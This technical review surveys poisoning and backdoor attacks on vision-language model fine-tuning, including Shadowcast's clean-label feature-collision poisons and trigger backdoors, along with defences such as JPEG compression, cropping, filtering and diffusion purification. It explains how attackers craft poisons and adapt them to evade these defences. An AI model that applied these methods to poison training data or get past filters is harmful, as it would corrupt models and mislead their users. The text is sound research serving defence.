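# Image purification and data filtering defenses against poisoned multimodal fine-tuning data

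## How poisoned examples enter vision-language fine-tuning and how a defence is scored

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text as input and writes text in reply, such as a caption or an answer to a question about the image. Developers usually adapt an existing VLM to a new domain by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of image-text pairs from that domain. In a data poisoning attack, an attacker adds altered examples (poisons) to this fine-tuning set. The finished model then gives the attacker's chosen answer in certain cases and handles everything else about as well as before.

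Researchers have tried to stop these attacks by cleaning the images, discarding suspicious examples, constraining training and repairing the model afterwards. Whether a method works depends heavily on the kind of poison and which part of the VLM it exploits.

### From image to answer

Most open VLMs combine a vision encoder, a connector and a language model. LLaVA, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, is a simple example. Its vision encoder comes from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on captioned pictures so that an image and a matching caption receive nearby vectors, called embeddings. The encoder turns an image into a grid of vectors $Z$, and the connector, a small trained layer, maps them into the space where the language model represents words. In the original LLaVA, the connector is a single matrix $W$, which produces $H = W \cdot Z$. *From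 Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, describes a small neural network instead. The vectors in $H$ have the same dimension as word vectors, so the language model can process them alongside the words of the question to generate its answer.

The language model receives an image's embedding, not its pixels, so it can barely distinguish two photographs with nearly the same embedding, however different they look to a person.

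Visual instruction tuning teaches the assembled model to follow requests. Each training example holds an image, an instruction and a response. In one LLaVA example, the image shows people packing luggage into a car in an underground garage, the instruction is a question about the type of vehicle, and the response is that it is a black SUV. Training raises the probability of the response $y$ given the image $I$ and the instruction $x$, by minimising $-\log p(y \mid x, I)$. This loss does not depend on whether $y$ is true, so the model learns false answers the same way it learns correct ones.

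Liu and colleagues first trained $W$ alone on 595,000 image-caption pairs, then updated $W$ and the language model together on 158,000 instruction examples. They kept the encoder's weights frozen throughout. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on VLMs, describes freezing the encoder as common practice. Recipes differ more in how they train the other components. Many use LoRA, which keeps the language model's weights fixed and trains small low-rank matrices added to them. Others train only the connector, as *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) does with the older model BLIP-2.

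### Why the data is hard to trust

Developers commonly gather training data by crawling the internet or paying crowdworkers (Xu, Yao and colleagues, *Shadowcast*, 2024), and they cannot guarantee that every image is safe. An attacker can also supply the whole dataset. *CBV* (2026) assumes an attacker who posts a poisoned dataset on a public repository for others to download, knows nothing about the victim's model, and takes no part in its training.

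Poisoned examples can also enter through fine-tuning as a service, where a company hosts a VLM and fine-tunes it on examples that customers upload. Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning*, note that the provider has little or no control over what those uploads contain. A customer may unknowingly upload poisoned examples, for instance ones it collected from freelancers.

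### Three kinds of poison

A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when a pattern called the trigger is present in the input. To plant one, Rong and colleagues pasted a small black square at the centre of 10% of the training images and replaced the correct answers with the phrase "Backdoor Attack!". After fine-tuning on the science quiz ScienceQA, LLaVA still scored 91.72% on ordinary test questions, but it produced the attacker's phrase on 97.32% of questions whose image carried the square. A person who compared the images with the answers would spot this poison immediately, but *CBV* and other work has produced backdoor examples whose answers fit their images.

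A feature-collision poison passes that comparison and needs no trigger. In the example from Xu and colleagues, the poison is a photograph of Joe Biden with a caption about Joe Biden. The attacker has altered the pixels, too slightly for a person to notice, so that the encoder's embedding of the photograph is close to that of a photograph of Donald Trump. To do this, the attacker looks for an image $x_p$ that minimises $\|F(x_p) - F(x_o)\|_2$ while $\|x_p - x_d\|_\infty \le \epsilon$. Here $F$ is the vision encoder, $x_o$ is the Trump photograph, $x_d$ is the untouched Biden photograph, and $\epsilon$ is 8/255, which means no colour value changes by more than 8 steps on a scale of 255. Fine-tuning ties the name "Joe Biden" to the region of embedding space where Trump's photographs lie, and the model then identifies Trump as Biden for any user who asks. Freezing the encoder helps the attacker,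 because the embeddings computed in advance stay valid for the whole training run. This is called a clean-label poison because the image and text match to the human eye; a mismatched pair would be dirty-label.

The remaining kind targets a later stage of training, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), in which each example holds an image, a question and two answers, one marked as better. The loss is $-\log \sigma(\beta m)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, $\beta$ is a scaling factor, and $m$ measures how far training has raised the log-probability of the better answer over the worse one, relative to a reference copy of the model. *DPOison-VL* (Jian and Yang, 2026) alters only the image. One of its examples shows a blue car and asks its colour, with "Blue" preferred to "Red". The text is correct, yet the trained model calls red cars blue. The attacker picks the pixel changes so that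 the weight update from this example points in the same direction as an update that would make the model prefer "Blue" for red cars.

Matching embeddings does not achieve this. When Jian and Yang put feature-collision images into the same preference data, the model called only 1.8% of red cars blue, compared with 66.5% under their own method at the same 5% poison rate. Stopping one of these attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence will stop the other.

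#### Patch and blended triggers

The type of trigger can also affect how many poisons an attack needs. A patch occupies one small region, like the black square, while a blended trigger is a faint second picture mixed into the whole image. The *BackdoorVLM* benchmark used about 1% poisons to teach LLaVA-1.5 to refuse any request that came with the trigger. The blended trigger worked on 97.3% of test inputs and the patch on 0.0%. With Qwen2.5-VL, a newer model, the figures were 64.3% and 5.2%. But at a 5% poison rate, the patch reached 99.3% on LLaVA-1.5. *BackdoorVLM* explains the blended trigger's advantage by proposing that part of its pattern is enough to set off the backdoor, based on maps of the encoder's attention for a couple of images.

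Cropping can remove a patch trigger completely, but every crop of a blended image still contains some of the trigger. Liu, Fang and Cong (2026) argue in *TCAP* that a filter that searches for attention concentrated on one spot (the "attention collapse" of Rong and colleagues) has no single spot to find when the trigger covers the whole image.

A trigger can also be in the text of the question, where processing the images cannot remove it. *BackdoorVLM* trained LLaVA-1.5 with a text trigger and an image trigger together. Afterward, the text trigger alone produced the refusal 100% of the time, while the image trigger alone never did.

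### Where a defender can act

Purification transforms every image before training, for instance by compressing it or regenerating it with a generative model. It aims to destroy the perturbation or trigger while keeping the content, and requires no access to the VLM and no clean reference data. But because the defender does not know which images are poisoned, the clean ones must be transformed too and may lose detail.

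A filter discards suspicious examples and leaves the rest unchanged. Filters vary a lot in what they require. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) scores examples with public pretrained encoders before anyone trains the VLM. The filter of Rong and colleagues and *TCAP* both need a trial run. The defender fine-tunes the VLM on the suspect data, records its attention on each example, removes those with unusual attention patterns and fine-tunes again on what is left. This requires a second training run and access to the model's internals, but neither filter needs clean data.

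A defender who controls the training run can limit which weights change, or add a penalty that discourages reliance on a trigger. Limiting which weights change is weak protection by itself. With 5% patch poisons, *BackdoorVLM* planted its refusal backdoor in more than 99% of cases whether it tuned only the vision encoder, only the language model, or LoRA matrices.

Some defences act after fine-tuning is finished. *Selective Channel Restoration for Backdoored Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repairs a VLM by resetting part of the connector to its pretrained values. This requires the weights of both the tuned model and its pretrained original, plus a small clean set, but not the poisoned fine-tuning data. Other methods leave the weights unchanged and examine or alter each incoming query, which adds computation to every query.

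The options depend on who the defender is. A company that runs a fine-tuning service holds the data, the weights and the training run, and could use all three together. Its customers can usually only clean or filter the data they upload. Someone who downloads a fine-tuned model from a stranger has only that model, and can restore the pretrained weights only if the original model is also public.

### What the scores measure

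Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test inputs on which the model gives the attacker's intended answer. For a backdoor, those inputs carry the trigger. For feature collision, they are ordinary photographs, and Xu and colleagues count a reply about a photograph of Trump as a success if it names Biden but not Trump.

An ASR is hard to interpret without a baseline. *BackdoorVLM* includes a jailbreak attack, in which the trigger is meant to make the model obey harmful instructions. LLaVA-1.5 obeyed 35.6% of these instructions before any poisoning. After patch poisoning, it obeyed 32.3% with the trigger and 26.1% without it, so the trigger accounts for about six percentage points of the 32.3% ASR.

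Clean performance is the model's score on ordinary inputs. For questions, this is usually accuracy. For captions, it is often CIDEr, which rates a caption by the phrases it shares with captions people wrote for the same picture. CIDEr depends heavily on style. Qwen2.5-VL scored 37.6 on a standard captioning set before fine-tuning and about 138 after fine-tuning on data that included poisons, which is too large a gain to come from better image recognition alone. The fair comparison for a defended model is therefore a model fine-tuned on the same data without the defence.

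Filters have scores of their own. Recall is the share of poisons that the filter flags, precision is the share of flagged examples that really are poisons, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean examples that the filter removes. Precision depends on how common the poisons are. With a poison rate $\rho$ (counted against the whole set), recall $R$ and false-positive rate $F$,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\rho R}{\rho R + (1-\rho)F}.$$

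A filter with 98% recall and a 5% false-positive rate has a precision of about 69% when a tenth of the data is poisoned. When a hundredth is poisoned, precision falls to about 17%, so about five of every six discarded examples are clean. Rong and colleagues and *TCAP* both test at 10% by default, so their precision figures are probably higher than the same filters would achieve against an attacker who poisons less of the data. Papers also calculate the poison rate differently. Xu and colleagues divide by the number of clean examples, which makes little difference at low rates.

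#### Why high recall can leave the attack intact

The poisoned examples that a filter misses can harm the model even when there are few of them. Rong and colleagues tested their filter on 6,218 ScienceQA training examples, about 622 of them poisoned. With InternVL2.5, the filter caught 97.91% of the poisoned examples and missed about 13, and the ASR after retraining was still 8.97%. With LLaVA, it caught a smaller share, 94.69%, and missed about 33, but the ASR was only 0.05%.

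Li and colleagues report a starker case with ToxicTextCLIP, an attack on the training of CLIP-style models. TraceGuard removed 91.33% of the attack's poisoned examples, but the attack success rate (ASR) rose from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a separate control experiment, the ASR was 78.98% after removing only the detected poisons and 1.55% after removing all of them.

An attacker can compensate for a filter by planting more poisons. Xu and colleagues needed only about 30 poisons beside 3,500 clean examples for their misidentification attacks to succeed more than 60% of the time. Against a filter with 90% recall, an attacker could plant 300 and expect 30 to survive. If those 30 are no weaker than the rest, the attack still succeeds. Patch triggers seem easier to defend against by filtering, since LLaVA-1.5 did not learn the refusal patch at all at a 1% poisoning rate. To find out whether a filter stops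 an attack, a defender has to retrain on the filtered data and measure ASR.

### Attackers who know the defence

Researchers publish their defences, often with code, so an attacker can read them before preparing any poison. An adaptive attack uses knowledge of a defence to get past it. Testing a defence on a wider range of ready-made triggers is useful, but it does not test the defence against adaptive attacks, because those triggers were not designed to evade it.

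Attackers can optimise their poisons against most defences. If the defender compresses images, the attacker can simulate compression while computing the perturbation and keep the changes that survive it. If a filter ranks examples by a score, the attacker can adjust the poisons until their scores look ordinary. An ASR measured only on attackers who ignore the defence is therefore best read as a lower bound on the ASR a determined attacker could reach.

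Evading a filter may weaken the attack, so a good test also measures how well the altered attack works without a defence. Li and colleagues gave an attacker full knowledge of TraceGuard and let it change both the images and the wording of a backdoor attack, BadCLIP++. Recall fell to 1%, but the altered poisons succeeded only 8.07% of the time with no defence in place, down from 87.40%. Evasion did help the attacker with a text-trigger backdoor, where spreading the target wording over two phrasings cut recall to 12.67% and raised the ASR after filtering from 1.55% to 16.49%.

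## JPEG compression and random cropping against Shadowcast

Shadowcast is the attack behind the Trump and Biden example. Xu and colleagues presented it in 2024 at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, as the first clean-label poisoning attack on VLMs. Researchers have since attacked newer models and other stages of training, but Shadowcast remains the reference case for this kind of poison, and Jian and Yang compare their preference attack with it.

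Xu and colleagues also tried to disrupt the poison images in two simple ways, by saving every training image as a JPEG and by randomly cropping and rescaling images during training. The attack remained mostly effective against both, and it was usually more effective when the attacker prepared for them.

### How an accurate caption teaches the wrong name

To craft one poison, the attacker pairs a photograph of Biden with a random photograph of Trump, then alters the Biden photograph using projected gradient descent. Each step calculates how every colour value affects the distance between the two photographs' embeddings, $\|F(x_p) - F(x_o)\|_2$, and changes the values slightly to reduce it. If a value moves more than 8/255 from its original value, the algorithm resets it to that limit. Xu and colleagues ran 2,000 steps per image, which took 86 seconds on average. The method uses only the vision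 encoder, so the attacker does not need the victim's language model.

An automatic caption for a photograph of a man at a podium may not name him, and a poison sample with that caption would teach the model little. Xu and colleagues therefore used LLaVA-1.5 to describe the unaltered photograph, then used OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5-turbo to rewrite the description so that it mentioned Joe Biden.

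Fine-tuning lowers $-\log p(t_d \mid F(x_p))$, where $t_d$ is this caption. Because $F(x_p)$ lies close to $F(x_o)$, the same weight update also makes "Joe Biden" more likely for photographs of Trump. The pair is in effect a mislabelled example, but a person checking the data cannot see the mismatch because it exists only in embedding space.

An image transformation defeats this if it moves the poison's embedding most of the way back towards that of the unaltered Biden photograph, even without restoring the original pixels. The example then becomes what it appears to be, an ordinary picture of Biden with a correct caption, and can safely stay in the training set.

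### Thirty poisons among 3,500 examples

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 on 3,500 clean images paired with detailed descriptions. They kept the vision encoder frozen and trained the language model with LoRA. They added between 5 and 200 poisons, equal to 0.14% to 5.7% of the clean set's size. Training made one pass through the data in batches of 128, so a run with 50 poisons took about 28 weight updates.

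They tested four tasks, each on 200 photographs that they had not used to craft poisons.

| Test photographs | Question | Attacker's intended answer |
|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | Who is this person? | Joe Biden |
| Check-engine light | What does this warning light mean? | Low fuel |
| Hamburgers and fries | Is the food in the image healthy? | Yes, it is nutritious |
| Children playing video games | Is this activity good for physical health? | Yes |

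The first two tasks are label attacks, in which the attacker wants the model to give one wrong name. The attack success rate exceeded 60% with 30 poison samples. With 50, it exceeded 95% for the Trump task and 80% for the warning light task.

In the other two, which Xu and colleagues call persuasion tasks, the attacker wants the model to give a misleading explanation. The poison captions describe real salads and football games, emphasizing vitamins or exercise. After training, the model praised a burger and fries for their fresh vegetables and protein. Searching for fixed words would miss many such answers, so GPT-3.5-turbo judged whether each reply matched the attacker's message. It agreed with human raters 99% of the time.

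The video game task has a high baseline. Even when trained only on clean data, LLaVA-1.5 described gaming as good for physical health for about half of the test photographs.

The attack also worked with question wordings that never appeared in the fine-tuning data, and the attacker did not need the victim's own encoder. Xu and colleagues crafted poisons on two other VLMs, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-v2, whose vision encoders differ from that of LLaVA-1.5, and used them against LLaVA-1.5. These poisons were weaker overall, but adding more of them raised the ASR in every task except junk food with MiniGPT-v2. A perturbation that still works on a different encoder probably does not rely on a very precise arrangement of pixels, so a defence that changes the pixels only slightly may not stop it.

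The developer would not have noticed the poisoning from ordinary benchmarks. The clean model scored 56.28 on VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about photographs, and 59.72 on GQA, a test of reasoning about everyday scenes. Xu and colleagues ran both benchmarks on poisoned models for every task at six poison rates. GQA scores stayed between 59.20 and 60.13. The lowest VizWiz score was 55.15, for the junk food task with 50 poisons, but with 100 poisons the score was 56.29, so the dip was probably noise.

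### What JPEG compression discards

JPEG makes image files smaller by storing fine detail less precisely than broad shapes. Compression may therefore remove an imperceptible perturbation, which might consist mostly of fine detail, but this depends on how coarsely JPEG rounds that detail.

An encoder first separates the image into one brightness and two colour components, and usually halves the resolution of the colour components in each direction. It then follows the standard, CCITT's *Rec. T.81* (1992), by dividing each component into 8×8-pixel blocks and subtracting 128 from every value to centre the values on zero.

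Next comes the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the 64 pixel values of a block as a mixture of 64 fixed wave patterns. Some of these patterns vary slowly across the block and some alternate from pixel to pixel. The amount of each pattern is its coefficient:

$$S_{vu} = \frac{1}{4}\, C_u C_v \sum_{x=0}^{7}\sum_{y=0}^{7} s_{yx} \cos\frac{(2x+1)u\pi}{16} \cos\frac{(2y+1)v\pi}{16}$$

Here $s_{yx}$ is the pixel in row $y$ and column $x$, while $u$ and $v$ set how quickly the pattern varies across and down the block. $C_0$ is $1/\sqrt{2}$, and the other constants are 1. The coefficient $S_{00}$ is eight times the block's average value. The transform is reversible, so this step loses no information.

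The loss occurs during quantisation, when the encoder divides each coefficient by a step size $Q_{vu}$ and rounds the result to the nearest whole number. The decoder multiplies that number by $Q_{vu}$ but cannot recover what the rounding removed. In CCITT's example table for brightness, the smallest step is 10, for a slowly varying pattern, and the step for the fastest-varying pattern is 99.

Suppose a block of the original photograph has a coefficient of 60 for the slow pattern and 0 for the fast one, and the attacker adds 20 to one of them. Either addition changes each pixel by at most 5 levels, within the limit of 8. For the slow pattern, the encoder computes 80/10 = 8 and the decoder restores 80, so the attacker's change survives. For the fast pattern, 20/99 is about 0.2, which the encoder rounds to 0, so the decoder restores 0 and the change is lost.

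A quality factor $q$ controls how severe this is. Shin and Song, in *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images*, a 2017 paper on fooling image classifiers, multiply the whole table by

$$s = \begin{cases} 50/q & \text{if } q < 50 \\ 2 - q/50 & \text{if } q \ge 50. \end{cases}$$

Quality 50 uses the table unchanged, quality 75 halves every step, and quality 25 doubles them. At quality 90, the fastest pattern's step shrinks from 99 to about 20, and the attacker's change of 20 survives in that pattern too. According to CCITT, halving the table's steps, as quality 75 does, usually gives a picture nearly indistinguishable from the source. A defender who wants to erase more eventually has to accept visible damage.

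These numbers also imply that JPEG can remove the fine part of an 8/255 Shadowcast perturbation and leave most of the coarse part. If the attacker brightens every pixel of a block by the full 8 levels, $S_{00}$ rises by 64. The step for that coefficient is 16 at quality 50 and 32 at quality 25, so the change survives both. If the attacker instead uses the highest-frequency pattern, within the same 8-level limit, its coefficient moves by at most about 53. That is barely enough to round up at quality 50, and it is lost at quality 25 when the photograph has nothing at that frequency. Shadowcast limits how much each pixel may change, but it does not restrict the changes to fine patterns.

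Rounding can enlarge a perturbation as well as remove it. For example, a coefficient might be 0 in the original photograph and have a quantization step of 40. If the attacker adds 19, the encoder divides by 40 and rounds 0.475 down to 0, which removes the change. If the attacker adds 21, the encoder rounds 0.525 up to 1, and the decoder restores the coefficient as 40, almost twice what the attacker added.

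### Training on compressed images

Xu and colleagues applied JPEG compression to every training example before fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5. The attack remained effective on three of the four tasks, even though they had not designed the poisons to withstand compression.

JPEG compression works far better against attacks on image classifiers that weren't designed to withstand it. Shin and Song attacked ResNet-50, a standard classifier, by altering 1,000 test photographs so that it would assign each to a particular wrong class. With changes of up to 7/255 per pixel, 99.2% of these attacks succeeded on uncompressed images, 9.6% after compression at quality 75, and 0.1% at quality 25.

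The compression setting could explain part of the gap, since success in the classifier experiment varied so much with JPEG quality. The attacks also differ in that each altered photograph in the classifier experiment has to be assigned to one specific class out of 1,000 by itself, while poisons act together on the same weights. Even if compression moves the poisons' embeddings part of the way back towards Biden, dozens of them may still shift the model towards the attacker's target. The search for the poisons ran for 2,000 steps, against 10 for the classifier attack, so they may have been strong enough to withstand more compression.

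*DP²-VL* (2026), a method that perturbs private photographs to protect them, also kept part of its effect after JPEG compression, but it lost more protection at quality 50 than at quality 75. Harsher compression might therefore weaken Shadowcast further, but it would also degrade clean images. ResNet-50 classified 70.7% of unaltered photographs correctly, 66.3% after compression at quality 75, 64.7% at quality 50 and 60.2% at quality 25. A VLM that trains on compressed images might adapt to some of this damage, although its frozen encoder cannot. The VizWiz and GQA scores for Shadowcast come from training without compression, so they don't measure how much compression would harm a VLM's performance.

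JPEG would probably do even less against a visible trigger such as a black square. It is designed to preserve what people can see, and the square's sharp edges produce large coefficients that rounding will not erase.

### Random resizing and cropping

Developers often crop training images at random to help a model generalise, and InstructBLIP's training includes this step. The software picks a random region of each image and rescales it to the encoder's input size. This could disrupt a feature-collision poison because cropping removes some of the altered pixels and shifts the rest relative to the encoder's grid, while rescaling blends neighbouring pixels and so smooths out fine patterns. Earlier work on image classifiers found that such augmentation can weaken poisoning.

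Shadowcast stayed effective on all four tasks when Xu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 with random resizing and cropping, even though the attacker had not accounted for the augmentation when crafting the poisons. On this evidence, cropping is a weaker defence than JPEG compression, which reduced the attack's effect on one task.

The likely reason is that the perturbation covers the whole photograph, as a blended trigger does, so every crop consists of altered pixels. Cropping also leaves the caption unchanged, and the poison still works if the remaining region has an embedding close to Trump's.

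### Attackers who simulate the transformation

To prepare for either defence, the attacker transforms the current image at each step of the search before measuring the distance between embeddings. In effect, the attacker solves

$$\min_{x_p}\; \mathbb{E}_{T}\,\|F(T(x_p)) - F(x_o)\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x_p - x_d\|_\infty \le \epsilon,$$

where $T$ is the defender's transformation and $\mathbb{E}_T$ is the average over its random choices. The limit $\epsilon$ stays at 8/255, so the poison is allowed no more visible change than before.

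An attacker can easily adapt poisoned images to random cropping by drawing a new crop at each step of the optimization. Over many steps, the search tends to find changes that work for most crops. Xu and colleagues found that these poisons were more effective than those made without cropping when the developer also trained with random cropping.

JPEG is harder to simulate, because the search needs gradients and rounding does not supply any. Changing a coefficient slightly almost never changes the rounded number, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere, and the attacker gets no hint about which way to move the pixels. Shin and Song solved this by replacing rounding with

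$$\lfloor x \rceil_{\text{approx}} = \lfloor x \rceil + (x - \lfloor x \rceil)^3,$$

where $\lfloor x \rceil$ is the nearest whole number to $x$. The result never differs from true rounding by more than 0.125, but it has a slope. At $x = 0.4$, for instance, true rounding gives 0 with slope 0, and the approximation gives 0.064 with slope 0.48. The search can follow that slope and push a coefficient past the halfway point, where the real encoder will round it up and keep it. All the other steps of JPEG already have usable gradients.

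Shin and Song's attack worked well against the JPEG quality factor it was designed for and badly against the others. They then computed gradients through four versions of the classifier at once, one without compression and one for each of three quality factors. The table gives the share of attacks on ResNet-50 that produced the chosen wrong class, with pixel changes of up to 7/255.

| Attack prepared for | No JPEG | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
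|---|---|---|---|---|
| No JPEG | 99.2% | 9.6% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Quality 25 only | 1.3% | 3.3% | 14.2% | 64.5% |
| All four | 97.2% | 90.5% | 84.2% | 69.1% |

Keeping the quality factor secret would help against an attacker who prepares for one setting, but very little against the combined attack, which prepares for all four. Even the harshest compression in the experiment, which lowered the classifier's accuracy on clean images by about ten points, let more than two thirds of the combined attacks through. Preparing for all four settings also barely reduced the attack's success when the defender did not compress at all, so an attacker has little reason to skip this step.

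Xu and colleagues put the same imitation of JPEG into Shadowcast's search. The resulting poisons had a higher ASR against compressed training data in most, but not all, of their comparisons. Compression may therefore still help in some cases, but a defender cannot know in advance which ones.

Xu and colleagues ran these experiments to see how robust their attack was. They tested no more elaborate defences, such as filters or generative purifiers, and they list the lack of work on defences as a limitation of the paper. They suggest adapting data filtering and adversarial training from image classification. In adversarial training, the developer generates poisons during training and teaches the model to resist them. They expect both methods to be difficult to adapt because VLMs use different loss functions and architectures, cost far more to train, and might perform worse with these defences.

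## Diffusion purification of imperceptibly altered photos

JPEG compression discards fine detail by a fixed rule, and the coarse part of a perturbation can survive it. Diffusion purification instead redraws the whole image with a generative model trained on a large collection of ordinary pictures. The model has learned what photographs look like, so the defender hopes the redrawn image keeps the content and drops whatever the attacker added.

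*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, the best-known version of diffusion purification, to protect image classifiers from altered test images. In the closest test on VLM fine-tuning data, which used photos that their owners had deliberately poisoned, DiffPure undid a little over a quarter of the effect. No one seems to have published a test of DiffPure on Shadowcast-type poisons before instruction tuning.

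### Adding noise, then removing it

A diffusion model is a neural network that removes noise from pictures. To generate a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. DiffPure starts partway through this process. It takes the suspect image $x_a$, adds noise up to a chosen time $t^*$ between 0 (no noise) and 1 (pure noise), and lets a pretrained diffusion model denoise the result. The noising step is

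$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\,x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise, with an independent draw for every colour value. The factor $\alpha$ is 1 at $t^*=0$ and falls towards 0 as $t^*$ grows, so the photograph fades while the noise gets stronger.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.9, roughly its value at $t^*=0.1$ on a commonly used schedule. If colour values run from −1 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32, or about 40 steps on the usual 0–255 scale. An attacker's change of 8 steps shrinks to 7.6. In any single pixel, that change is indistinguishable from the noise, so the denoiser gets almost no information about it and fills in what an ordinary photograph would probably have there.

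Nie and colleagues proved a general version of this. They showed that adding noise to both clean and attacked images never increases the statistical distance (the KL divergence) between their distributions. With enough noise, the two distributions become nearly indistinguishable.

How much noise is enough depends on the shape of the perturbation, though, because noise averages out over an area. The mean of 256 independent noise values with a standard deviation of 40 has a standard deviation of only 2.5. If the attacker brightens a whole 16×16 block by 8 steps, the shift of 7.6 in the block's average is about three times that. A denoiser that can detect the shift will tend to preserve it, because a slightly brighter patch is normal in a photograph. Nie and colleagues report a related limitation, that DiffPure cannot defend against corruptions of colour.

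### How much noise to use

More noise removes more of the perturbation, but also more of the photograph. Nie and colleagues bound the distance between the purified image $\hat{x}$ and the original, unattacked image $x$. With high probability,

$$\|\hat{x} - x\| \le \|\epsilon_a\| + \sqrt{e^{2\gamma(t^*)}-1}\;C_\delta + \gamma(t^*)\,C_s.$$

Here $\epsilon_a$ is the attacker's perturbation, $C_\delta$ and $C_s$ are constants, and $\gamma$ grows with $t^*$. The last two terms are the damage that purification itself may do, which is zero at $t^*=0$ and increases with $t^*$.

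Nie and colleagues measured how the amount of added noise affects accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32-pixel pictures in ten classes. At $t^*=0.075$, a classifier labelled 91.03% of clean pictures and 77.43% of attacked pictures correctly. Increasing the noise to $t^*=0.1$ lowered accuracy on clean pictures to 89.02% and raised accuracy on attacked pictures to 81.40%.

The defense added far more noise to portraits. In that test, the classifier had to decide whether the person wore eyeglasses, and the attacker could change each colour value by up to 16 levels.

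| Noise time $t^*$ | Clean portraits | Attacked portraits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 93.87% | 89.47% |
| 0.5 | 93.77% | 90.63% |

A purifier built on another kind of generative model left accuracy on clean portraits at 99.43%, though it stopped none of the attacks. By comparison, diffusion lowered accuracy by at least five points on glasses, an attribute that is easy to see. At $t^*=0.5$ on the common schedule, the photograph's pixel values have shrunk to less than a third of their size, and the model has to generate a good part of the face. The person may keep the glasses and still look like somebody else. For a VLM that is supposed to learn names, the change in identity is the loss that matters, and a test for glasses would not detect it.

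Purification can also damage text in images. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier measurement in which DiffPure lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on TextVQA, a set of questions about writing in photographs, from 37.1% to 20.9%. In the paper's own experiments, much of this kind of damage came from resizing. Many purifiers shrink every image to 256×256 pixels, the size their diffusion model works at. This lowered the TextVQA accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer VLM, by 35.7 points. A nearly identical purifier that processed the image in overlapping full-resolution tiles lowered it by 4.0 points. A defender whose fine-tuning data is full of charts, labels or scanned pages would need the tiled approach.

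### Photos that their owners poisoned

*DP²-VL* (Miao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) addresses a privacy threat. An attacker collects a person's photos from social media, writes captions that give the person's name, belongings and relationships, and fine-tunes a VLM on the pairs. Anyone can then show the model a new photo of that person and ask who it is. To prevent this, the person alters their photos before posting them. The poisoner is therefore the person protecting their privacy, and purification helps the attacker.

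Miao and colleagues take the vectors $z$ that LLaVA-1.5's connector outputs for each photo and use 1,000 steps of projected gradient descent to find pixel changes of at most 8/255 that move the photo's vectors away from $z$ and towards $-z$. Each photo has its own target, but together the protected photos shift to a region of embedding space that contains no unaltered photos of the same person. The malicious user's model learns to associate the person's name with that region, so it does not produce the name when shown a new, unaltered photo.

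A few dozen Shadowcast poisons can teach a model one wrong name, but a photo owner who wants to keep a model from learning to identify the person in the photos has to alter nearly all of them. With none of the photos protected, the fine-tuned model identified the person in 94.00% of tests that used general requests such as "describe this image". The rate fell to 50.69% with 80% of the photos protected and to 2.14% with all of them protected.

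Miao and colleagues use two scores. $ASR_{id}$ is the share of test cases in which the fine-tuned model correctly infers the person's identity or an attribute tied to it. $ASR_{aff}$ is the share in which it correctly infers what the person owns or how they are related to someone else. Both measure the malicious user's success, so a low score is good for the owner, and effective purification raises it.

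The tests cover seven kinds of photo, with ten identities in each. One kind shows a person alone, one shows a person with a possession such as a pet or car, and the others show people with classmates, colleagues, partners, family or friends. Miao and colleagues applied JPEG or DiffPure to the protected photos, used LoRA to fine-tune LLaVA-1.5 on the results, and asked it about test photos. $S$ is the number of purification steps, and they treat 250 as the stronger setting. The first table gives $ASR_{id}$ / $ASR_{aff}$, in percent, for brief prompts asking for a general description.

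| Photos | JPEG 75 | JPEG 50 | DiffPure, $S=100$ | DiffPure, $S=250$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity ($ASR_{id}$ only) | 16.50 | 24.40 | 28.15 | 22.30 |
| Ownership | 20.63 / 15.22 | 27.85 / 22.22 | 32.40 / 25.10 | 25.60 / 19.42 |
| Classmate | 8.75 / 6.51 | 11.33 / 8.76 | 14.20 / 10.15 | 10.10 / 8.55 |
| Colleague | 8.33 / 6.58 | 9.33 / 9.09 | 11.50 / 11.15 | 8.25 / 7.80 |
| Couple | 1.85 / 10.78 | 4.22 / 14.44 | 6.45 / 17.25 | 4.15 / 12.30 |
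| Family | 1.20 / 5.50 | 3.67 / 8.06 | 5.22 / 10.85 | 3.10 / 7.25 |
| Friend | 18.33 / 16.20 | 28.50 / 24.00 | 32.33 / 28.42 | 24.15 / 20.10 |

The second covers complex prompts, which ask directly about things like a person's profession or who owns an object.

| Photos | JPEG 75 | JPEG 50 | DiffPure, $S=100$ | DiffPure, $S=250$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity ($ASR_{id}$ only) | 19.33 | 27.55 | 31.42 | 26.80 |
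| Ownership | 24.79 / 17.71 | 30.86 / 26.71 | 35.12 / 29.80 | 28.45 / 23.10 |
| Classmate | 10.33 / 8.12 | 14.50 / 11.20 | 17.60 / 14.33 | 13.20 / 10.45 |
| Colleague | 10.11 / 9.64 | 12.45 / 12.22 | 14.22 / 14.60 | 10.50 / 11.22 |
| Couple | 3.42 / 12.56 | 7.34 / 16.12 | 10.56 / 19.38 | 8.12 / 15.40 |
| Family | 2.47 / 7.47 | 6.62 / 10.17 | 9.10 / 13.29 | 7.20 / 9.85 |
| Friend | 22.33 / 19.45 | 31.24 / 27.12 | 36.45 / 31.82 | 29.33 / 25.40 |

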